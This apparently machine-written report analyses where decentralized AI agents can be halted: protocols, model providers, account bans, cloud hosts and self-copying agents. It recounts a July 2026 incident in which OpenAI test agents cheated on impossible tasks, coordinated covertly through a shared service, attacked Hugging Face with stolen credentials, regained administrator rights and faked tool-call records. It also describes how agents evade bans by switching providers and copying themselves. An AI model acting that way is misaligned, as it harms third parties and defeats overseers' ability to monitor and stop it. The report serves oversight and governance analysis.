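# Where decentralized AI agents can still be halted

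## What keeps an AI agent running, and what counts as a control point

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The program sends the model a goal and a description of the situation, and the model replies with a next action, such as a web search or a payment. The program performs the action and sends the model the result. This cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. Since late 2024, technology firms and open-source groups have published agent protocols, which are shared formats that agents use to find and message each other or to call tools.

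Some of these protocols let two agents deal with each other directly, without a marketplace or messaging company. Nobody runs such a network as a whole, so nobody can expel a fraudulent or malfunctioning agent from it. But an agent needs computing power, software, internet addresses and money, and it gets most of them from businesses that can refuse to supply it. Whether anyone can still halt a decentralized agent depends on what each business can stop and how quickly the agent's operator can find another supplier.

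### A purchasing agent and its suppliers

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a small market in which its Claude models did all the negotiating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes how Claude interviewed employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend, and the agents made 186 deals in one week. The agents negotiated with one another but relied on other people's services throughout. NDTV reported that the market ran on Slack, an office messaging service, and that the 69 participants received their budgets as gift cards. The employees brought the goods to the office themselves.

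Now take Slack away. Suppose that a small manufacturer sets up an agent to buy replacement pumps, and that this agent messages the sellers' agents directly. It still needs:

- a language model to choose each step;
- a computer, and often two: a modest one for the program that carries out the steps and a far more powerful one for the model;
- a name or address at which other agents can reach it;
- tools, such as a connector to the company's stock database;
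- money, or at least authority to spend it;
- services that accept its actions, among them the seller's ordering system, the bank and the courier.

The manufacturer probably owns the modest computer and the stock database, and other firms supply nearly everything else. The agent depends on some of these services more than others. It can do nothing without a model, while losing the courier only prevents it from getting its pumps.

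### What the protocols do, and what they leave in place

Three protocols recur in this field. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes how the application that contains the model requests a list of tools from a server, receives a name, a description and an input format for each, and then calls the ones the model picks. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), from an open-source community, also connects agents to agents, and is meant to do so without any central company.

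MCP is widely used. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. A growing share of MCP tools can change things outside the agent as well as read data. Acharya and Gupta cite a survey of 177,436 tools in which this share rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

Under A2A, an agent publishes a card, a short file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the card normally sits at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, though a client can also get it from a registry or from its own settings. The buyer's agent reads the card, picks an interface it supports and sends a message. It gets back either a direct answer or a numbered task, which it can follow until the task succeeds or fails. The exchange doesn't reveal which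 model or tools the seller's agent uses. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations back A2A. It also describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal on shopping and merchant agents that discuss products and prices over A2A while a companion protocol authorizes the payment.

ANP goes furthest toward decentralization. In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that a few large platforms hold most data and services, and want "point-to-point, de-platformized connections" instead. Each agent has a decentralized identifier (DID), and its owner proves control of it with a cryptographic key instead of an account at a central company. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a caller may start from a readable handle, which resolves to a DID. The DID leads to a document with verification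 keys and service locations, and another file describes what the agent offers and how to call it. The two sides then authenticate. In the handshake that *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes, agent A sends a signed request containing its DID, and agent B fetches A's DID document, checks the signature and issues a temporary token.

*Beyond Message Passing* notes that the form of DID that ANP recommends points to a file on an ordinary web domain. Chang and colleagues consider it an advantage that ANP runs mainly on existing infrastructure: web servers, encrypted web connections and the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. An agent finds others by reading a list at a fixed path on a domain it already knows, or by asking a search service with which agents have registered. So when the manufacturer's agent deals with a pump seller over ANP, they don't use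 a marketplace, but each side still depends on a domain registrar, a DNS operator and a web host. Both also have to get their models and bank accounts elsewhere, since ANP doesn't provide them.

Peer-to-peer messaging therefore removes only the platform in the middle. Losing that platform still makes intervention harder, because a marketplace can watch both sides of a deal and expel either. ANP also offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company that forwards the agents' messages from reading them.

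### From internet choke points to agent control points

People have asked before who can stop activity on a network with no center. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace outside the sovereignty of governments, and in 2000 President Bill Clinton likened China's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jello to a wall. Zittrain (2003) predicted in *Internet Points of Control* that control would take hold, and showed where.

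He divided the path of data into five stages: the source, the source's internet service provider (ISP), the networks in the middle, the recipient's ISP, and the recipient. A different party can intervene at each stage. The publisher of illegal material has the clearest legal responsibility but may be hard to reach because it is anonymous or abroad. The recipient's ISP had almost no liability in 2003, but it was local and had assets under a court's jurisdiction. Large ISPs were also few, and the ten biggest in America held more than 66% of the market by revenue at the end of 2000.

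Pennsylvania had just applied this in a 2002 law that required ISPs to cut off access to child pornography within five business days of a notice from the attorney general. The ISP WorldCom refused to act on informal notices, so a judge ordered it to block five sites. Within days, WorldCom replied that a few were already offline at the source, perhaps because it had alerted the companies hosting them, and it blocked two others itself.

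Laura DeNardis, an engineer and scholar of internet governance, extended the idea from ISPs to the whole system of names, standards, networks and payments. In a 2014 talk with Joanne Myers, *The Global War for Internet Governance*, she pointed out that private companies do most of the front-line work of governing the internet, and that asking who should control it makes little sense because it has so many separately run layers. In one of her examples, financial companies cut off WikiLeaks' funds after it published American diplomatic cables, which they could do without access to the content. *Governance by Infrastructure* (DeNardis and Musiani, 2014) describes the general pattern as a shift from governance of infrastructure to governance by infrastructure.

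In this literature, a point of control is a place in the internet's architecture or governance from which someone can restrict or shape flows of information. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) gives a similar definition and traces it to Zittrain, DeNardis and the computer scientist David Clark. For agents, the thing to control is a running program and its effects, so this report defines a control point as a service that an agent depends on and whose operator can refuse, suspend or withdraw it. The protocol specification is not a control point under this definition, because nobody can withdraw a published format from an agent that already has the code for it.

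### Three results of using a control point

Halting an agent means stopping its running process. If the manufacturer's agent runs on a rented server and the server company switches the machine off, the agent stops mid-negotiation. Withdrawing the model has nearly the same effect. The program may keep sending requests, but each one returns an error, and the agent takes no further steps until somebody supplies another model.

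Blocking an agent's action or preventing it from starting new copies of itself leaves the existing process running. If a bank declines a payment, the agent can try a different seller or card. If a cloud company refuses to open an account, the agent can't start a second copy there, but the first copy keeps running.

One service can produce more than one of these results, or have less effect than its operator expects. If a web host deletes an agent's DID document, strangers can no longer verify the agent, which blocks new dealings. However, partners that have already issued the agent a token can keep communicating with it until the token expires, and the agent's process keeps running. Halting an agent is also not permanent, because anyone with a copy of its files and a spare computer can start it again.

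### Six tests of a control point

How much a control point is worth depends on the answers to six questions. The older internet cases show why each one matters.

- Is the service necessary? An agent that loses a price-comparison tool can read the sellers' web pages instead. No agent can do without a model.
- How long does replacement take? Replacement time is how long an agent or its operator needs to obtain a substitute. Zittrain observed that senders of spam, shunned by mainstream ISPs, simply used badly configured or permissive servers overseas. At the other extreme, Brazil had a direct undersea cable to Europe in planning from 2012 and hurried it along after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013. In 2015, by Ortiz Freuler's account, officials were still presenting the project to the press.
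- Can the service's operator see the agent? Under the July 2026 version of MCP every request carries the client's name, and the name of the tool travels in a header where a gateway can read and filter it. The client fills in its own name, however, so a dishonest one can put anything there. A company relaying encrypted ANP messages sees less still.
- Who has legal authority to act, or to make the operator act? This may be a court, a regulator, or the operator itself under its own terms of service. The hosts that WorldCom alerted could remove material under their terms without waiting for a judge.
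- How fast can the operator act? Five business days was a demanding deadline for an ISP in 2002. Anthropic's agents closed 186 deals in a week.
- Who else does the action hurt? WorldCom maintained that it could not separate Pennsylvanians from its other customers, so its blocks applied to every subscriber it had.

These tests can conflict. A domain registrar may have clear authority and act quickly, but still achieve little if the agent can register a new name within minutes. Cutting power to a region would halt almost any agent running there, but no court would accept the harm to others in the area.

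### Four ways to supply the model

The answers depend most on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on someone else's servers, and the agent reaches it over the internet through an API, a programming interface that usually requires an account. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and run it on suitable hardware, usually GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. A company can also offer an open-weight model as a hosted one. This gives four arrangements.

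| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who, apart from the agent's operator, can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary hosted model | Its developer, or a cloud partner | The developer or partner, by closing the account |
| Open-weight model hosted by a third party | A hosting company | The hosting company, though others may offer the same model |
| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | The agent's operator, on somebody else's machines | The owner of the machines, by ending the rental |
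| Open-weight model on owned hardware | The agent's operator | No model or computing supplier; only someone who can seize the machines or cut their power or connection |

Outsiders can see less of the agent, and have less power over it, further down the table. A company that hosts a model processes the text of every request and can check it for signs of fraud. A company that rents out GPUs usually sees a customer account, a bill and a pattern of use. When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware (a locally run model), no supplier sees the text of requests or this account, billing and usage information.

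An agent can also switch between arrangements or use several at once. The manufacturer might pay for a proprietary model to handle negotiations and keep a smaller open-weight model on an office computer for routine orders. If the proprietary model's supplier closes the account, the manufacturer may be able to replace it within minutes by changing a setting, provided that the smaller model can negotiate well enough.

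The four arrangements differ only in who supplies the model and the machine it runs on. In all four, the purchasing agent needs an address, funds and a seller that will accept the order.

### Agents that pay their own way

So far the manufacturer has paid the agent's bills and been able to switch it off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when the manufacturer is no longer involved. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and manages the resources it needs to keep running, and that makes its own plans and carries them out online, without needing a person to keep it going.

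The definition includes four properties. Operational independence means the agent performs tasks without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it obtains and uses enough money, computing power and paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its strategies or tools when conditions change.

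Qu and colleagues describe four levels leading to this state, each of which removes a way of stopping the agent. The pump buyer is at level 1. It uses tools over many steps, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and computers, and revoking the credentials stops it. At level 2, the agent controls its own funds, typically in a cryptocurrency wallet, and earns enough to cover its running costs. It still runs on a single host or account, so shutting that down disables the agent however much money it has. A level 3 agent rents further machines, transfers its keys and memory to them, and treats each machine as disposable. At level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code, tests the changes, and adapts when platforms act against it.

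Parts of a self-sovereign agent already exist. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete. They say most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, and can be ruined by a change in one platform's rules. In April 2026, they wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed. They expect central controls to make such agents rarer but not to rule them out.

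### When new copies outrun takedowns

From level 3 upward, halting one process no longer settles the matter, because other copies remain. Qu and colleagues put the condition for survival as a race between two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts, platforms or authorities remove them. The paper gives no measurements of either rate, so the numbers below are illustrative.

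If an agent has ten copies, and each day one new copy appears and two are taken down, the population shrinks by one a day and is gone in ten days. If two new copies appear each day and only one is taken down, the population grows by one a day, reaching twenty after ten days and forty after thirty.

Fixed rates are a simplification, since more copies can make more copies. Suppose each copy produces one new copy every ten days, and the authorities can take down at most two a day. Ten copies produce one new copy a day at first, lose two, and die out in about a week. Forty copies produce four a day at first, lose two, and number about 74 after ten days. At twenty copies, copying and takedowns balance. Whether the same enforcement effort succeeds therefore depends on when it begins, which is one reason the speed of a control point matters so much.

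Using a control point to halt agents raises the takedown rate, and using one to prevent new copies lowers the spawn rate. Blocking actions works more slowly, by cutting off the income the agent uses to rent machines. The preventive measures that Qu and colleagues suggest mostly aim to limit new copies and income: watching for unusual patterns of automated purchases of computing resources, adding costs for fully automated participants, and requiring proof that a human is present in sensitive settings.

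Comparing the spawn rate with the takedown rate also assumes that copies are taken down one at a time, which suits a population in which each copy has its own host, account and money. Copies that share a service can be stopped together. If all forty call a hosted model through one account, suspending that account stops them all, however fast they were spawning. Qu and colleagues see the same weakness in a shared wallet, since the developer can hold back every copy by withdrawing the funds.

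## Hosted models: cutting an agent off from the company that runs its model

The company that runs a hosted model, the provider, can stop an agent at any step by refusing its next request. The provider doesn't need to know where the agent's own program runs or which other agents it is dealing with.

### How a provider refuses an agent

When the pump manufacturer signs up with a provider, it gets an account and one or more API keys, which are long strings of characters that work like passwords. The agent's program attaches a key to each request. The provider's servers look up the account, check that it is allowed to use the requested model, run the model and send back the next action. They may also pass the text through classifiers, which are automated filters that look for forbidden uses.

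Models ordinarily retain no information between requests, so the program sends the goal, the task history and the latest result with each request. The agent's memory stays on the manufacturer's computer, and closing the account doesn't delete it.

A provider can refuse at four levels:

| Measure | What stops working | Who else it affects | What the operator needs to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | One step of one agent | Usually nobody | A different request, or another way to the goal |
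| Revoke a key | Every agent using that key | The customer's other programs with the same key | A new key |
| Ban the account | Every agent using any of its keys | All the customer's other work with that provider | A new account, or another provider |
| Withdraw the model | Every agent using that model | All the model's customers | Another model |

The mildest measure Anthropic uses is blocking requests as they arrive. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), safeguards on the company's most capable models block requests for ransomware, mass data theft and similar activity.

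When the company refuses an agent's request, the agent's program determines what happens next. A simple program reports an error and stops. Many programs wait and try again, which helps in a brief outage but not against a ban. Others send the same request to the next model on a list of substitutes, so the agent continues after a short delay with a different model making its decisions.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

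The largest known withdrawal of a hosted model began at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, according to Asia Times. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, available only to selected customers.

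The directive prohibited access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic thus had less than seven hours between receiving the order and the end of the day, whereas Pennsylvania gave internet providers five business days in 2002. Anthropic says Fable 5 had been released to hundreds of millions of people.

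Legal authority mattered as much as technical ability. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted government requests to voluntarily take Fable off the market. Anthropic also disputed the directive, but complied at once.

The cut-off was far broader than the directive. Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality, so Americans lost access along with everyone else. An API key identifies an account but not the citizenship of the person who benefits from the answer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that customers had built the models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so a foreign employee could use them without logging in to Anthropic.

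Access came back more selectively. In late June, Bove reports, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Admitting a hundred known organizations is much easier than identifying the foreigners among hundreds of millions of users. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and by July 1 Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

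#### What the agents could use instead

Neither Anthropic's statement nor Bove's report includes figures on where the affected agents' requests went during those weeks. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that called the two models, disable it or redirect it to another model, and keep a record of any substitute. Anthropic still offered Claude Opus 4.8, so some customers could switch without opening a new account.

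The time needed to replace a model probably varied widely. An agent with an automatic fallback could have continued within seconds if the substitute was good enough. A company without a fallback first had to find out which of its systems used the models, and the lawyers recommended checking customer commitments, data rules and testing requirements before switching.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the suspension achieved. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that let people use Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right about the other models,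 anyone who wanted this ability could get it from one of them the same evening.

The suspension is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a model from everyone within hours, but weaker evidence that doing so halts agents, because an agent that fell back on Opus 4.8 kept running with the same account and provider. To stop a particular agent, the provider has to identify its account and close it.

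### What account bans catch

Anthropic has published more about its bans than about most of its other controls. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who was behind it, how much the model had contributed and the actual or potential damage.

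Most misuse already involved agents, with about 80% of the account holders misusing Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run software. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

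Nobody can calculate what fraction of malicious users Anthropic catches from the 832 accounts. The researchers selected them from Anthropic's bans because they had enough detail to classify, and nobody can count the malicious accounts Anthropic missed. A person whose account is banned may also have another one.

### Stolen keys and resold access

An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need their own account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. During their intrusions, these groups stole companies' AI keys from the companies' software suppliers. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

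Requests made with a stolen key come from an established account whose owner has passed any checks the provider makes and is paying the bill, so much of what the provider knows about its customers is no help against this kind of theft. Revoking the key also interrupts the owner's legitimate programs, which gives the provider reason to be sure first.

Three weeks is a long time for attackers this fast. In one case they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A provider that takes days to notice a stolen key can still end a long campaign, but it will be too late to stop many of the individual break-ins.

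A revoked key may also be easy to replace. One of the operators downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. These credentials were of many kinds, and in its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many were for AI services. But someone who collects credentials on that scale is more likely to find another AI key than someone who steals one by luck.

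Criminals also resell the access they obtain. Anthropic describes the resale of access to networks and online services as an established trade, and model access fits the same business. The reseller holds the accounts, which may be genuine, stolen or opened under false names, and buyers send their requests through them. The provider sees many people's work mixed together under one account. Banning that account cuts off all of its buyers, but only until the reseller moves them to another.

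Bans therefore have to outpace new accounts, just as takedowns have to outpace new copies. Suppose a reseller holds 1,000 accounts and opens 50 a day. If the provider bans 40 a day, the reseller's stock grows and buyers notice only short interruptions. If it bans 100 a day, the stock is gone in 20 days. Identity and payment checks slow down new accounts, and better detection speeds up bans.

Some customers want large quantities of the model's answers to train their own model on, a technique called distillation. Anthropic prohibits competitors from doing this, and its September report lists illicit distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. It was the only kind that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Once a distiller has trained a separate model, banning their accounts doesn't stop them from using it.

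### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up their own communication channel and used it to organize an attack on another company. OpenAI had more power over these agents than any provider has over its customers' agents, because it owned the models and ran the environment where the agents' programs worked. The incident therefore tests, under conditions that favor the provider, whether it can halt agents that coordinate without permission.

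The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity to measure what the models could do. ExploitGym's developers estimated that about 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

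The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but all of them could fetch software packages through the same internal service, Artifactory, where agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. The July agents wrote messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, using AI models for much of the reading.

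About 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others. The agents wrongly believed that an automated examiner would check how they had obtained their flags, and they hoped to learn how it worked from data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack.

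#### How the agents stopped

OpenAI's technical report and the METR investigation together give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | They investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI | It took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a clean copy |
| July 12, about 01:30 UTC | Unknown | A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment |
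| July 13 | Hugging Face | It locked out the remaining agents, which kept running |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI | It stopped the active ExploitGym runs, then blocked the test altogether |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI | It shut down the research model chiefly responsible, along with related versions |

The June alert was the first clear opportunity to stop the agents. According to OpenAI, its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights. They repaired the service, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

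The clean copy of Artifactory held none of the old messages. Even though the old channel had been deleted, agents in the new runs were communicating again by 17:00 UTC on July 8, about 20 hours after the first of them started. A company that removes one messaging service to stop agents from cooperating can expect similar results if the agents have any other shared place to write.

The largest stop may have been accidental. Wijk and colleagues found that all eleven agents they had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early July 12. They suspect an outside process killed them, because so many agents ended together with no earlier discussion of their budgets running out, but they could not identify the process. With the coordinators gone, activity on the board had fallen considerably before Hugging Face acted on July 13.

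Hugging Face could block the agents' actions but not stop their processes, which continued to run at OpenAI. It revoked credentials and asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a compromised customer workspace they were using as a base. One agent decided to wait after its credentials expired. Another took the error message as a sign of heavy traffic, and a third posted a notice to the board that a login no longer worked.

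When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. Staff investigated and stopped the active runs. In the first hours of July 20, they ended six processes that the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 unauthorized administrator accounts. The same day, Hugging Face confirmed that the stolen credentials OpenAI had found matched its case.

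More than three weeks passed between the first alert and the decisive stop, and for nearly all of that time no one had decided to halt the agents. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Once it decided to halt the agents, it could do so without understanding their messages or removing their coordinators one by one. Around 95% of the agents in the attack used the internal research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, so each depended on OpenAI for its next step.

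#### What stopping the agents left behind

Agents had left software and credentials in several places. On Hugging Face's servers, a small program checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a program keeps running after the agent that installed it has stopped, but it does nothing new unless someone sends another command.

Leftover credentials were also used inside OpenAI. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory, and used it to make themselves administrators again. These agents had not taken part in the original break-in. Even after agents are halted, someone still has to find what they built and revoke any credentials they stole.

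OpenAI also took days to find every running copy of the model. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the affected family and locked away the weights, the files containing the models. On July 25 it stopped the remaining training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version that was receiving little traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it.

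### Thirty-five seconds from order to halt

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research systems. *Control Room* describes a system that tracks research jobs across the company, including training, tests and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the models running jobs. If they find a problem, they can raise an alert or, in more serious cases, pause the job. The monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. When that job next requests model output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

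The delay arises because the servers keep a temporary copy of each permission instead of checking it every time. A stopped job can still get answers until that copy expires. In thirty-five seconds, the program on Hugging Face's servers could have checked for commands seven times. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

Control Room also has to withstand attacks by agents, such as the July agents' attack on Artifactory. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut itself off. But an ordinary fault can also stop a great deal of research at once.

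The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene. Control Room would have made little difference on June 27, because staff looked at the evidence and let the run continue. Its automatic pauses could help more with that kind of mistake if the monitoring models detect the danger.

The 35-second figure also applies only to research jobs. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said its customer services run on a more centralized system with its own means of taking models offline, but the article gives no time for doing so. A customer such as the pump manufacturer can't assume that OpenAI would stop its agent that quickly.

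### What a provider can see of an agent's purpose

A provider can read everything in an agent's requests, but the customer's program decides what those requests include. A dishonest operator can describe a break-in as an authorized security test, or split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

Even an honest request may not show whether the work is legitimate, because a program's owner and an attacker may both ask a model to find the program's weak points. Anthropic handles some of these cases by identifying the customer. Guru and colleagues describe a verification program that lets security professionals keep using Anthropic's models for work that the safeguards might otherwise block. Verification adds information that the text of the request lacks, though someone who steals a verified customer's key would presumably benefit from it too.

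Patterns across many requests can reveal more than a single request. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100. Its operators used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, but several low-risk accounts used at least as many. The operators stood out because they had connected Claude Code to hacking tools through MCP and let it carry out one stage after another by itself. A filter that judges each request separately could easily miss that, so Anthropic has been developing signals for long chains of autonomous action.

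A provider can look back over a chain only if it has kept the requests. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that the policy puts some customers off. A company that sends a provider its prices and contracts may prefer one that deletes them immediately, and a criminal may prefer such a provider too.

Agents can also falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of the records from the July incident, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples they found were small trials, and the agents mostly didn't alter their written reasoning, in which they discussed the deception openly. OpenAI controlled the computers and could compare different logs, but when a customer runs the agent, the provider usually has only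 the results that the customer's program sends back.

OpenAI's ordinary customers would have faced more scrutiny than the July agents did. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public services would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, but thought the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

### When an agent can switch providers

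So far each provider has acted alone, which is less effective when an agent uses a routing service. The service accepts requests in one format and forwards each to one of several providers, so the agent's operator needs only one account and one key. If the first provider returns an error, the service can try a second. The request contains the task's history, so a different model can take over in the middle of a negotiation.

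Replacing the model then takes seconds, as long as the second model can do the work, and the operator may not notice. If a task is harmful, the agent can try several models until one does it, so the outcome depends on the provider with the weakest safeguards.

The routing service is itself a control point, though. It can see requests to all the providers, and it can cut the agent off from every one of them by closing the customer's account. If it uses its own accounts with the providers, they may see the routing service as their customer and have no direct way to single out the pump manufacturer. Banning the service would cut off everyone else who used it, so a provider would do better to ask the service to find and remove the offender, which takes time and depends on the service's cooperation.

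Routing can also undermine the withdrawal of a model. During the June suspension, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through a managed service or secondary platform. It also advised them to check their own fallback settings and the short names their programs use for models, since an old setting could still point to a suspended model.

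An operator can avoid the outside service by running routing software, such as LiteLLM, on its own computer with a separate key for each provider. No intermediary can then stop the agent by closing a single account, so each provider has to recognize the problem and refuse separately. Some attackers in Anthropic's September report target LiteLLM installations, which may hold keys to several providers.

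Suppose an agent can use four providers and switches only when one bans it. If each provider takes a week to detect it, the agent can run for four weeks. If the first provider warns the others and they ban it immediately, it can run for only one. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about the operations it disrupts with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Bove reports that after the June suspension, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. A common scale would help the companies agree on which weaknesses are urgent, but a banned customer could still move to another provider unless the companies also shared information about accounts.

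Even if four providers act together, they can refuse only the requests they receive. The last substitute on the agent's list may be an open-weight model that its operator runs on rented GPUs. In that case, the company that owns the machines can stop the agent.

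## Cloud servers, rented GPUs and electricity

The company that owns a machine can stop an agent running on it by switching the machine off or withdrawing the customer's access. This works whatever the agent is doing, and the company does not need to read its messages. But someone must first identify the machine the agent is using, and the company needs a lawful reason to act.

### Renting a server and renting GPUs

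An operator who runs an open-weight model on rented equipment often has two suppliers, one for an ordinary server and one for GPUs. The pump manufacturer's own program, which sends messages and keeps the order history, fits on a virtual server, a part of a physical computer that behaves like a separate machine. Many companies rent these for a few dollars a month. The model needs GPUs with enough memory to hold its parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data center GPU, holds 141 gigabytes, so the manufacturer would need a machine with eight of them. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit on one H200.

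Losing the ordinary server stops the agent at once, but an operator with a recent backup can start the program on another company's server within minutes. If the agent loses its GPUs, the program keeps running but has no model to determine its next step. The operator must then find another eight-GPU machine and copy the model to it. Copying takes over two hours at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Switching to a hosted model avoids the wait, but then a provider can read the agent's requests again.

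The company hosting the agent's server can see which internet addresses the agent contacts, though encryption usually hides the contents. The company renting out the GPUs may see only a customer's server sending it requests all day, which would look the same if the customer were a legitimate business.

### From a complaint to a stopped machine

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has gone wrong and is breaking into suppliers' ordering systems. One supplier notices and checks its logs for the time of the attack and the internet address it came from. It sends these details to the hosting company that holds the address. The company looks up which customer was using the address at that minute, checks that the traffic matches the complaint, and decides what to do with the machine.

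The hosting company can cut the network connection, which leaves the process running but unable to reach a model, a victim or another agent. It can also freeze a virtual server and copy its disk and memory, which may hold the agent's instructions, task history and any stolen passwords. Switching the machine off ends the process and erases the memory, though usually not the disk. Suspending the account stops all the customer's machines and prevents them from starting more.

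A careful hosting company copies the data before it switches anything off. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a government agency require a host to preserve records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order.

Stopping an agent through its hosting company can fail at several points. The host may never learn of the attack, since it can't read encrypted traffic and relies on victims' reports or unusual traffic patterns to detect one. The address the attack came from may belong to a relay or to another victim's computer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly from another customer's workspace at Modal, so the account holder's name would not have led anyone to OpenAI.

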